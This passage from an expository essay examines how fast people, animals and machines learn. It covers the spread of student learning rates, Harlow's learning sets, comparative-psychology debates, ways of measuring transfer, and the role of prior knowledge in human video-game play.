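which is zero at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. Suppose that each practice opportunity adds 0.1, about the typical gain in the study. A student who starts at 65% has log odds of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. One opportunity raises this to 0.72, and converting back gives

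$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.72}} \approx 0.67$$

so the student has gained about two percentage points. A student at 90% who gains the same 0.1 moves only to 90.9%. The scale counts the two gains as equal because there is less room for improvement near the top. Getting from 65% to 80% takes (1.39 − 0.62) ÷ 0.1, or about eight opportunities.

The team's growth model assumes that a student's log odds on each skill rise in a straight line:

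$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

Here p is the chance that student i gets a task on skill k right on the first try, after T earlier opportunities to practise that skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average θ, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket is the learning rate, with an average δ and the same two kinds of adjustment. If some people are simply fast learners, the student adjustment δᵢ should vary a lot from student to student.

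Learning rate hardly varied between students, but starting levels ranged from about 55% correct in the lower half of students to 75% in the upper half. This was despite the students having met the requirements for their courses and usually having had lectures or readings first. The table shows how many opportunities students needed to reach 80% correct.

| How the students differ | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
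|---|---|---|
| Starting level, with everyone learning at the average rate | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Learning rate, with everyone starting at the average level | 7.9 | 6.9 |

A slower learner needed only one extra opportunity to keep up with a faster one. The team confirmed that the model could detect large differences in rate by testing it on simulated students who had them. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports the same pattern in more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courses. Students' preparation in mathematics strongly affected where they started but had almost no effect on how fast they improved.

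Koedinger and colleagues suspect that the differences in starting level come from unrecorded earlier practice. They cite experiments on mental rotation in which the learning curves of children and adults match if the adults are assumed to have started with about 2,000 more trials of practice.

If people learn at such similar rates, a few volunteers would be enough to establish how fast people learn a given skill. But even on the team's own figures, the rate depends on the skill, so any human baseline would have to be specific to a skill. Learning rates for the middle half of students spanned 0.018 log odds per opportunity, while those for the middle half of skills spanned 0.132, about seven times as much.

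### How similar is similar?

In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics classes, disputes the word "astonishing". He calculates that a student at the 75th percentile learns about twice as fast as one at the 25th if progress is measured in log odds, and 1.5 times as fast if it is measured in percentage points.

The doubling seems to depend on treating the slower learners as the students who started lower. The slower learners gained 1.7 percentage points on their first opportunity and the faster ones 2.6. Those gains differ by a factor of two in log odds if the slower learner starts at 55% and the faster one at 75%. But the study ranked students by learning rate and by starting level separately, so its slow learners are not the same people as its low starters. From a shared starting point the ratio is about 1.5, and the 7.9 and 6.9 opportunities in the table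 give a ratio of only 1.1. (The figures disagree because each is a separate median over 27 data sets.) Skycak's point that a comparison of quartiles leaves out exceptional people is stronger.

Skycak's other objection is stronger. The model starts counting after the lecture, so anything a student learned from the lecture counts toward the starting level, not the learning rate. Two students might know equally little beforehand, but one leaves the lecture at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions, while the other leaves at 55% and needs 13. Their learning rates would be 0.08 and 0.09 log odds per question, so the student who needed about a quarter as much practice would have the slightly lower rate. Skycak also gives an anecdote about an exceptional child who got the top mark in a calculus exam after about 400 problems, while a class that had done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of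 5. The objection doesn't depend on this anecdote, because whenever an experimenter explains a task before counting trials, some of the learning happens before the measured curve begins.

Skycak also suggests that software may hold back fast learners by cutting a subject into very small steps, which would make learning rates look similar across learners.

### The answers that enter the calculation

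In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) repeated the analysis on data from MATHia, a tutoring system made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They used 821,890 observations of more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. The spread of learning rates was again small, though it varied by topic. Judging from each topic's average rate and spread, a student at the 75th percentile learned about 4% faster than one at the 25th in the most uniform topic and about 30% faster in the least uniform. They warned that "all is not well" with the model on these data, because its estimates of some average starting levels were very imprecise.

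The students practised very different amounts, and a larger sample can't fix that problem. In one online college course, only 16% of the practice sequences (one student working on one skill) ran past ten attempts, but they supplied 80% of the answers. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the original 27 data sets and refitted the model after dropping everything beyond a student's tenth attempt at each skill. In the 20 data sets that allowed a comparison, the spread of starting levels changed by a median of −1.5%, while the spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The average learning rate rose by only 18%, so learning rates also varied more relative to their average.

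Lee and colleagues also fitted short and long sequences separately in the nine data sets that had enough of both. The spread of learning rates was larger for the short sequences in all nine. In a middle-school geometry course, it was 0.095 log odds for sequences of up to ten attempts and 0.013 for longer ones.

One likely reason is that the model fits a straight line to a curve that bends. Suppose two students gain 0.2 and 0.1 log odds per attempt for ten attempts and then stop improving. Lines fitted to those ten attempts have the right slopes. Lines fitted to a hundred attempts have slopes of about 0.006 and 0.003, so the students look almost identical, although one learned twice as fast. The bend can't be the whole explanation, because in this example one slope is still twice the other. The amount of practice also depends on performance. Some tutoring systems move students on once they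 have mastered a skill, while other students keep practicing without improving. Lee and colleagues show that the published spread depends on a choice that the original study never examined. They don't try to decide between these explanations or claim that students learn at very different rates.

Data from Campus AI, an app with exercises written by language models, offer a partial check because the student's performance has little effect on what the app selects for practice next. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), who all work at the company, analysed 7,161 students. Slower learners needed 8.3 opportunities to reach 80% and faster ones 7.0. Differences in starting level again produced a much wider gap, 12.2 against 2.8. But the students still decided when to stop, and half of them practised three skills or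 fewer. With so little data on each person, this kind of model pulls individual estimates towards the average, which probably makes people's learning rates look more alike than they are.

Other ways of measuring give larger differences. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, the fastest learner of Python moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. That ratio is based on lessons per session, so it reflects how quickly people work as well as how much they learn from each exercise. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* is better evidence for a stable trait. It followed 22 people through 64 visual learning tasks and found that some consistently did better than others. All 64 tasks were similar, though, so the result doesn't show that the same people would be quick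 at languages or games.

Experience can also change the learning rate. In *Motor Skills Enhance Procedural Memory Formation and Protect against Age-Related Decline*, piano players started higher on a finger-tapping task than non-players and improved faster on the first day. People with high intelligence scores also started higher, but did not improve significantly faster.

People clearly differ in how well they perform at the start, and this result held in every refit. It is still unclear how much they differ in learning rate, because the estimate depends on the skill, the amount of practice and the point from which practice is counted. A usable human baseline would have to specify all three.

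### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow published experiments in which the learning rates of individual monkeys changed enormously. A monkey chose between two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, one of which always earned a reward. After a block of trials, Harlow replaced the pair with two new objects. The monkey could only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but the result showed which object was rewarded. The monkey should then choose the same object again if it had earned a reward and switch if it had not. A monkey that had learned this rule would be right half the time on the first trial and every time on the second.

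*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) reports that Harlow's monkeys were at first right on about 65% of second trials, but on more than 95% after they had worked through enough problems. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set. *Structure learning in action* recounts his observation that most animal experiments treated learning as an isolated episode on a single task, which is not how animals learn in everyday life. A monkey that needed many trials to solve an early problem needed only one to solve a later problem of the same kind, so a single figure for its learning rate would have been meaningless without a record of what it had done before.

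Psychologists soon used learning sets to compare species. Rats given a similar series of objects reached only about 75% correct on trials 2 to 10, even after 78 problems. By the 1960s, published comparisons ranked rhesus monkeys first, then smaller monkeys, then cats, with rats and squirrels near the bottom. The ranking looked plausible because it matched what most people already believed about animals.

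But rats see poorly and smell very well. Zentall reports that when experimenters replaced the objects with odours, the rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys. The earlier gap between rats and monkeys therefore came largely from the choice of stimulus.

Counting trials on a single problem gives stranger results. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* collects averages from several studies of how long animals take to learn which of two visual stimuli earns a reward:

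| Species | Average trials to learn |
|---|---|
| Spider monkeys | 177 |
| Marmosets | 180 |
| Rhesus macaques | 200 |
| Mice | 400 |
| Harbour seals | 500 |
| Rats | 640 |
| Chimpanzees | 300 in one report, 1,260 in another |

Taken literally, the second chimpanzee figure would mean that chimpanzees learn more slowly than mice. Few people would accept that, but if they reject it, they can't take the rest of the ranking at face value just because it looks sensible.

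Giving every species the same task removes some of these problems. *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* trained monkeys, tree shrews and rats to pick out a flickering light from two distractors. Tree shrews improved in much the same way as monkeys but levelled off at about 70% correct, against 85% for the monkeys. Rats learned more slowly and had a lower ceiling. Whether tree shrews should be grouped with monkeys therefore depends on whether the comparison uses learning rate or final accuracy. The task may also suit one species' eyes better than another's, which would make the comparison unequal.

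### Bitterman's alternative to equal conditions

M. E. Bitterman, an American comparative psychologist, argued in the 1960s that experimenters could never make conditions equal for different species. For example, nobody knows how many hours without food make a fish as hungry as a rat. He proposed "control by systematic variation", in which the experimenter tests each species with many levels of hunger, rewards and kinds of stimulus. If rats succeed and fish fail at every level of hunger, hunger doesn't explain the difference.

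Bitterman also preferred to compare patterns of learning rather than raw speeds. In one of his tests, repeated reversal, an animal learns that A earns a reward and B does not, and then the experimenter swaps them again and again. Rats get quicker over successive reversals, but in Bitterman's early experiments fish did not. The test compares each species with its own earlier performance. Poor eyesight should slow an animal about as much on the tenth reversal as on the first, so it can't easily explain why one species improves and another doesn't.

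The method can rule out only the variables that experimenters have thought to test, and only over the range they tried. Later experimenters, using different training conditions, did find goldfish that improved with successive reversals.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

The British psychologist Euan Macphail drew a more radical conclusion. In 1985 he wrote that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence, except for humans, whom he credited with a unique capacity for language. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarizes his argument that learning by association accounts for most intelligent behaviour, that its mechanisms are much the same across species, and that contextual variables can explain the gaps between species. These variables are how an animal perceives the task, the movements the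 task requires and how much the animal wants the reward.

Most of the experts who replied to his 1987 paper disagreed. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

Zentall trained pigeons to peck the odd one out of three coloured keys. They rose from the chance level of 33% to about 50% by favouring one colour, then stopped improving. When there were 25 stimuli, 24 of them the same colour, the odd one stood out from its background and the pigeons learned the task very quickly, even though random pecking would have succeeded only 4% of the time. An experimenter who had stopped at three keys might have concluded that pigeons could not learn the task.

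Examples like this show that context can hide an ability, but not that it explains every gap. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species and that some animal behaviour goes beyond association. *Arthropod Intelligence?* gives a counterexample from picture sorting. Primates learn faster when a single feature decides the category, so that it helps to attend only to that feature, but pigeons do not. Hunger or clumsiness would affect a pigeon on both kinds of sorting, so neither explains the missing advantage well.

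Macphail's hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on some condition that nobody has tried. Zentall asks how an experimenter could know they had found the best conditions for a species, and treats the hypothesis as a challenge to keep looking, which seems the right way to use it. The hypothesis is probably false as a claim about all vertebrates, but it is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on one task presented in one way.

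### From pigeons to language models

Context also affects how fast machines learn. A language model that receives a game as a long list of numbers, while people see a picture, is much like a rat faced with Harlow's objects. The available actions may suit a person with a keyboard better than a program that writes text, and a different harness can change a model's score even if its weights stay the same. A fast learning curve therefore shows that a system can learn the task quickly, but a slow one shows only that it didn't under those conditions. The same is true of people, who may learn slowly because they are bored or unfamiliar with the controller.

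Motivation fits models less well, because they don't get hungry. The nearest equivalents are the instructions in the prompt and the amount of computation the experimenter allows before each action. Bitterman's method, however, works far better on machines than on fish. An experimenter can give fresh copies of the same model a game as text, as an image and as code, with a hundred different prompts, and no copy retains anything from earlier tests. A pigeon brings what it learned from one version of a task to the next.

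Macphail's starting assumption does not apply to comparisons between people and language models. Vertebrates share ancestors and many mechanisms of learning, so it was reasonable to ask for strong evidence before declaring one species more intelligent than another. People and language models have no common origin, so there is no reason to presume that they would learn equally well under the right conditions.

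Context also matters differently to someone who wants to know what a machine can do. A comparative psychologist treats a rat's poor eyesight as a nuisance that hides its ability to learn. For the user of an AI system, poor perception is a real limit on what the system can do, though a developer might soon remove that limit with a better harness.

Past experience is the hardest thing to match. Harlow could count the problems each monkey had solved, and an experimenter who needed a beginner could use an untrained monkey. A language model is never a beginner in that sense, and it might learn quickly for the same reason as Harlow's experienced monkeys, which solved new problems in a single trial because they had already solved many others.

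## How is transfer measured in people and in machines?

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or doing another, as with Harlow's monkeys, and a measure of generality has to take account of it. Suppose two systems each need 50 trials to master their first task. One needs 50 more for every later task. The other transfers some of what it has learned and needs 10% fewer trials for each task than for the one before. After 20 tasks, the first system has used 1,000 trials and the second about 440, and the second now masters a new task in about seven trials. A test that gave every task to a fresh copy of each system would show no difference between them.

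Researchers have several formulas for transfer, and these can rank the same learners in opposite orders.

### Student pilots and a ground trainer

In the standard design, an experimental group practises task A before learning task B, while a control group learns only task B. Flight schools care about the difference because an hour in a trainer on the ground costs less than an hour in the air. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, gives two formulas. Let C be the average number of hours the control group needs in the aircraft to reach a fixed standard, X the number the experimental group needs, and S the hours the experimental group spent in the trainer. Then

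$$\text{percentage transfer} = \frac{C-X}{C}\times 100, \qquad \text{transfer effectiveness ratio} = \frac{C-X}{S}$$

Percentage transfer and the transfer effectiveness ratio are both calculated from the savings, which is the amount of practice on task B that earlier practice made unnecessary. Percentage transfer doesn't account for how much earlier practice there was. The transfer effectiveness ratio divides the savings by that amount, so a ratio of 1 means that each hour in a flight trainer saved an hour in the air, on average.

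Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave beginners at the University of Illinois 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a trainer alongside their flying lessons. The table gives averages for the students who passed their final flight check. Its last column uses the prices of $22 an hour for the aircraft and $16 an hour for the trainer, instructor included.

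| Trainer hours | Aircraft hours | Hours saved | Percentage transfer | Effectiveness ratio | Saved per extra trainer hour | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 11% | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The group that spent eleven hours in the trainer had the best results on savings and percentage transfer but the worst on the effectiveness ratio, and its training cost more than training without the trainer. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that the trainer stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hour. Only the three-hour group needed less total practice, on the ground and in the air, than the control group.

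These numbers are less certain than the calculation suggests, because each group had only 9 to 14 successful students and the averages leave out everyone who failed. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated the point at which each student's ratings reached the passing standard. The savings were almost the same by this measure, but students varied so much that chance could easily explain them.

Another formula compares performance on a given day with what direct practice would have achieved. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, applies it to an experiment by Mark Singley and John Anderson in which people learned to use computer text editors. If T is the time per edit, then

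$$\text{percentage transfer} = \frac{T_{\text{first day}} - T_{\text{switched}}}{T_{\text{first day}} - T_{\text{stayed}}}\times 100$$

Beginners took 115 seconds per edit on their first day with an editor called ED. On the third day, people who had spent the first two days on a similar editor took 46 seconds per edit with ED, and people who had used ED all along took 44. Practice on the similar editor therefore saved 69 seconds, compared with 71 for practice on ED itself, which is 97% transfer. Dividing the same 69 seconds by the beginners' 115, as in the pilots' formula, gives only 60%. This figure is lower because the 115 seconds include the 44 that people still needed after practising on ED itself.

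### Identical elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that counted heavily against the idea that studying certain subjects strengthens the mind in general. Schools had long used this idea to defend teaching Latin and geometry. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand trials, they estimated the areas of other shapes. All but one person had improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on less similar shapes. Even estimating neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills, since one person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two share identical elements.

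It is hard to define an element. National Academies' *Transfer* points out that the theory becomes circular if a researcher first observes transfer and then infers that the tasks must have shared elements. Singley and Anderson avoided this by writing out the elements of three text editors as 107 if–then rules and counting how many rules each pair of editors shared. Two of them, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line at a time, while the third, Emacs, showed a whole page. The participants were students at a secretarial school, who edited text for three hours a day over six days.

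The table uses the formula that gave 97%, but applies it only to the time people spent planning. The last column comes from Taatgen's model.

| Stage of the edit | Switch | People | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
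| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Predictions based on shared rules were correct that people would transfer more between the two line editors than from either to Emacs, but they underestimated transfer every time. For changing a line in Emacs, they predicted less than half of the observed transfer. Taatgen argues that the elements that transfer are smaller than rules. To delete a line, the user presses control-k in Emacs and d in EDT. These count as different rules, but only the key differs, so someone who knows one has little left to learn about the other. Taatgen's model fits the results better, but he built it long after they were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

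Intuition is a poor guide to which elements matter. National Academies describes an experiment in which bilingual speakers said one sentence twelve times, getting faster, and then said its translation just as fast, even though their mouths were making different movements. In another experiment, people practised alphabet arithmetic on ten letters for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials. The extra time they took for each additional step through the alphabet fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. When the experimenters introduced ten new letters, for which the memorized answers were no use, the extra time rose almost all the way back to where it started.

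People can also have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In one experiment, participants read about a general who splits up his army because a large force would set off explosives on the way to a fortress. They then tried to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning healthy tissue. The story suggests sending weak beams from several directions, but few participants used it unless the experimenter hinted that it was relevant. A low transfer score can therefore mean either that the learner lacked the knowledge or that nothing prompted the learner to apply it.

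### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the two tasks are closely related and far when they are not. Someone who can use a Samsung phone will manage an iPhone, which is near transfer. Getting better at mathematics by studying Latin would be far transfer.

That single scale combines several differences. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner carries over: the kind of skill, the kind of performance change the experimenter looks for, and whether the learner must remember to use the skill unprompted. *A Special Issue Introduction* lists the other six, which concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (speech or writing, for example). When a student learns about percentages in class and uses them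 in a shop a year later, the field of knowledge is the same but almost everything else about the context has changed. Barnett and Ceci thought these complications made it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments that gave children chess lessons, music lessons or exercises for working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information over a short time. Compared with control groups, the trained children's overall gains on cognitive and school tests were 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. Most of this gain seems to have come from the use of passive control groups, which do nothing special. An active control group does some other new activity, so both groups share the excitement of starting something new and the expectation of improvement.

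| Training | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, near transfer to other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Near transfer survived the stricter comparison and far transfer almost vanished.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report a larger analysis that also covered video games and combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It was 0.00 after they kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Only three chess samples met that standard, so the result for chess is less certain than the one for working memory. *The effectiveness of serious games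 for training of attention and executive functions*, a 2026 review of nine studies, similarly found that games consistently improved the abilities they trained, while wider benefits varied and were often absent.

Gobet and Sala's estimate of zero is the kind of single number that Barnett and Ceci objected to. Gobet and Sala defend it by arguing that sampling error explains all the variation between the meta-analyses, which leaves no real differences between types of training to account for. That is a good defence for the studies they pooled, in which people took a training programme and then a cognitive or academic test, but it doesn't apply to combinations of training and task that those studies left out, such as ten years of school followed by a first job.

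### Are people as general as they are supposed to be?

These results are a problem for the view that people are the model of general intelligence. An adult who trains working memory for weeks gets better at memory tasks but, as far as anyone can tell, at nothing else. Engineers would call a machine that improved this way narrow. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, but Sala and Gobet think this is because able people take up chess and stay with it. Perhaps people are general in that they can learn a great many skills, one at a time, with each skill helping them learn only closely related ones.

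Part of a reasonable reply comes from Thorndike and Woodworth, who noted that they had tested how well people did on other tasks, not how quickly people could improve at them. Practice might raise the learning rate without changing the starting level. Harlow's experienced monkeys, for example, still had to guess on the first trial of each new problem, so a test of that trial alone would have shown no transfer.

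*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who hoped that good lessons would help children keep learning after they left school, and a literature in which some researchers can hardly find transfer and others see it everywhere. Learning to read shows how both could be right. Suppose a child spends 500 hours learning to read, and this later saves one hour on each of 5,000 tasks that would otherwise take 100 hours. Percentage transfer to any one task is 1%, which an experiment would probably miss. Across all the tasks, the child saves 5,000 hours, so the transfer effectiveness ratio is 10. The National Academies adds that people take successful transfer for granted and notice it mostly when it fails.

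Reading helps with other tasks because it is a component of them, as the theory of identical elements would predict. Harlow's monkeys got faster at solving new problems of the same kind. Neither case shows that thinking hard about one subject makes people better at thinking about everything. But if a few components are part of most of what people do, a learner who has mastered them will appear general and will actually be general for many purposes.

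### The same sequence for people and networks

The formulas so far leave out the damage that learning task B can do to what the learner knew about task A. Neural networks are known for this problem, which their designers call catastrophic interference. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, measured both effects by giving about 300 people and 300 small networks the same tasks. Each network received its trials in the same order as one of the people.

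The learners had to say where on a circular planet each of six plants grew in summer and in winter. One rule linked the seasons. For example, a plant's winter position might always be 120° clockwise from its summer position. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without announcement. The rule stayed the same for a third of the learners, shifted by 30° for another third and shifted by 180° for the rest. After 120 trials with the new plants, everyone went back to the original ones and got no more feedback about winter.

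The more similar the new rule was to the old one, the better people and networks did on the new plants, but similarity also caused more interference. When the old plants returned, networks whose rule had shifted by 30° applied the new rule to them, while those whose rule had shifted by 180° went back to the old rule. This happened because, after a small shift, a network reused the internal dimensions in which it had stored the first task, and so overwrote it. After a large shift, it built a second set at right angles to the first, which took longer but preserved the old knowledge.

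People varied more. Of those who had learned a rule shifted by 30°, 47.5% applied it to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers and the others splitters.

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the new plants arrived (1 = perfect accuracy) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they had never been shown | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on summer positions, which they had to memorize | 0.60 | 0.67 |
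| Correctly recalled whether a plant came from the first or second half | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Changing the size of a network's initial weights could make it behave like either group. Both kinds of network learned both tasks, so a test of final performance would not have shown the difference. The lumpers would have scored better on a test of transfer alone, and the splitters on a test of memory for the first task.

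*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise found interference in people and a network when two tasks depended on similar but not identical features. These findings show only that people and networks produce similar patterns of results. The networks in Holton and colleagues' main experiment were linear and had only two layers, which made them easy to analyse but very unlike a modern language model.

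### The order of practice

The order of training examples can matter as much as their number. In *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025) had people press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another for yellow dots moving down or blue dots moving up. Answering correctly required using both colour and direction. Networks did an abstract version of the task. Some learners went from easy to hard examples, some had only hard ones and some had a random mixture. A fourth group had a deliberately bad order, for instance mostly yellow dots at the start and mostly blue ones at the end, so they could do well for long stretches by attending to direction alone.

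Strittmatter and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a tiny network for each order of training examples. On a final test with hard examples, the easy-to-hard order beat the random one by about one standard deviation and the other two by more than two. With the bad order, 99.97% of networks were above 65% accuracy at the end of training, but none were above 65% on the test. Networks that had started with random or hard examples eventually recovered with much longer training, but those that had started with the bad order never did. The 200 human participants also learned best from easy to hard and did worse with the bad order. Their experiment took about five minutes, so it is unknown whether the harm would have lasted.

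In other experiments, the same training order affected people and networks differently. Strittmatter and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned categories better when they practised one task at a time, while networks did better with the tasks mixed together. Dekker (2021), in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, found that people benefited from learning individual rules one by one before combining them, and that standard networks did not. Models with an explicitly modular structure behaved more like people. Training both learners on the same sequence is therefore not necessarily a fair comparison. Bitterman's advice about animals, to try several orders on each learner before deciding which is better, applies here too.

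### Transfer between an agent's tasks

A language model with fixed weights can't overwrite what it learned in training, but as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, it also carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless it writes notes for itself. An agent's transfer from one task to another therefore depends on what its harness saves, until its developers train it further.

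The student pilots' design suits such agents. One copy of the agent starts task B with notes from task A, and another starts with none. Suppose the first copy made its notes over 20 attempts at task A and then needs 30 attempts at task B, while the copy without notes needs 40. The savings are 10 attempts, percentage transfer is 25% and the transfer effectiveness ratio is 0.5. The two copies are otherwise identical, unlike any two groups of students. A careful experimenter would add an active control, a third copy with notes of the same length from an unrelated task, in case having any notes makes the agent work more carefully. The choice of task B determines how far the learning must transfer. Learn2Play Bench uses re-shuffled games, which test near transfer.

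None of this measures the most important transfer in a language model, which is from its original training to everything it does afterwards. The control group would have to be an untrained copy, which would produce gibberish and never reach the standard, so the formula would have no value for C. Human volunteers present a similar problem because they bring decades of experience to a new game, and no experimenter can recruit a control group of adults who have none.

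## How much of human learning speed comes from prior knowledge?

Whether a person or a machine looks like the more efficient learner can depend on whether the comparison counts an adult's decades of experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave forty people a small platform game without instructions. The player has to guide a robot up ladders to a princess while avoiding flames and an angry pink creature. People took just under a minute and about 3,000 key inputs, while a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, needed about 4 million.

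### One game counted three ways

At the human rate of 3,000 inputs a minute, the agent played for about 22 hours. The table is calculated for a 20-year-old player who is awake 16 hours a day.

| Counting starts at | Person | Agent | Who needed less experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first trial | 1 minute | 22 hours | The person, by a factor of 1,300 |
| Birth, or the start of training | 117,000 hours | 22 hours | The agent, by a factor of 5,000 |
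| The start of evolution | Hundreds of millions of years of selection | The same, through its designers | No usable count |

Counting from birth is unfair to the person, because after 22 hours the agent could play one game and do nothing else. Hours are the wrong unit for counting from the start of evolution, because ancestors passed on their genes and not what they had learned. The agent also benefits from evolution, because its designers built in some of their own knowledge. Its network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen, so it starts out treating things that look alike as alike. This is probably why the agent needed nearly twice as many inputs when Dubey and colleagues gave things of the same kind different textures.

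### What happens when players lose their knowledge

For the main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door. They changed how things looked or how the controls worked but kept the underlying game the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the version took away | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
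|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| How to climb a ladder (it now took a zigzag of key presses) | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5,942 |
| What objects are for (keys, spikes and ladders became plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| What objects are for, with misleading pictures (a ladder looked like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Which surfaces are usable, and that similar things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
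| What objects are for, and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge except ladder climbing | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to nearly 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

Players slowed down most when they couldn't use their most general knowledge. Turning objects into plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the time players took, and hiding those blocks among decoys added another 3.4. Players who could recognize the key and the door nearly always went to the key first, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. False knowledge was worse than none, since misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did.

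Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, with rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Losing all this visual knowledge made people about 11 times slower. The true effect is probably larger, because nobody could play for more than 30 minutes and many people gave up on the hardest version, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the same factor of 11 applied to the small game, people would still need about 120 times fewer inputs than the agent. Some of the remaining advantage must come from knowledge the experiment didn't remove, such as the idea that a game has a goal. The rest could come from a better way of learning, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

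### Core knowledge

The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler grouped core knowledge, the early expectations that the ARC puzzles rely on, into objects, number, geometry and agents (things that pursue goals). According to the infant research that Dubey and colleagues cite, babies as young as two months expect an object to hold together and move as a whole. They start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognize particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped players in the game, with the earliest helping most.

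Benchmark designers try to confine tasks to core knowledge because every human player has it, whatever their schooling or culture. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation allows objects, agents, basic geometry, and simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. It bans letters, written numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

These rules remove much of the advantage that people get from culture, but they leave the knowledge that helped Dubey's players most. A game of plain blocks with no decoys would satisfy the rules, and people would still know to investigate a block that stands out. So the comparison is fair only if the machine has the same core knowledge and can apply it to its input.

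### Patel's count from birth

The best-known comparison between people and language models counts the words a person takes in from birth. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a frontier model, and calls the gap close to a millionfold. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times Patel's estimate for a person.

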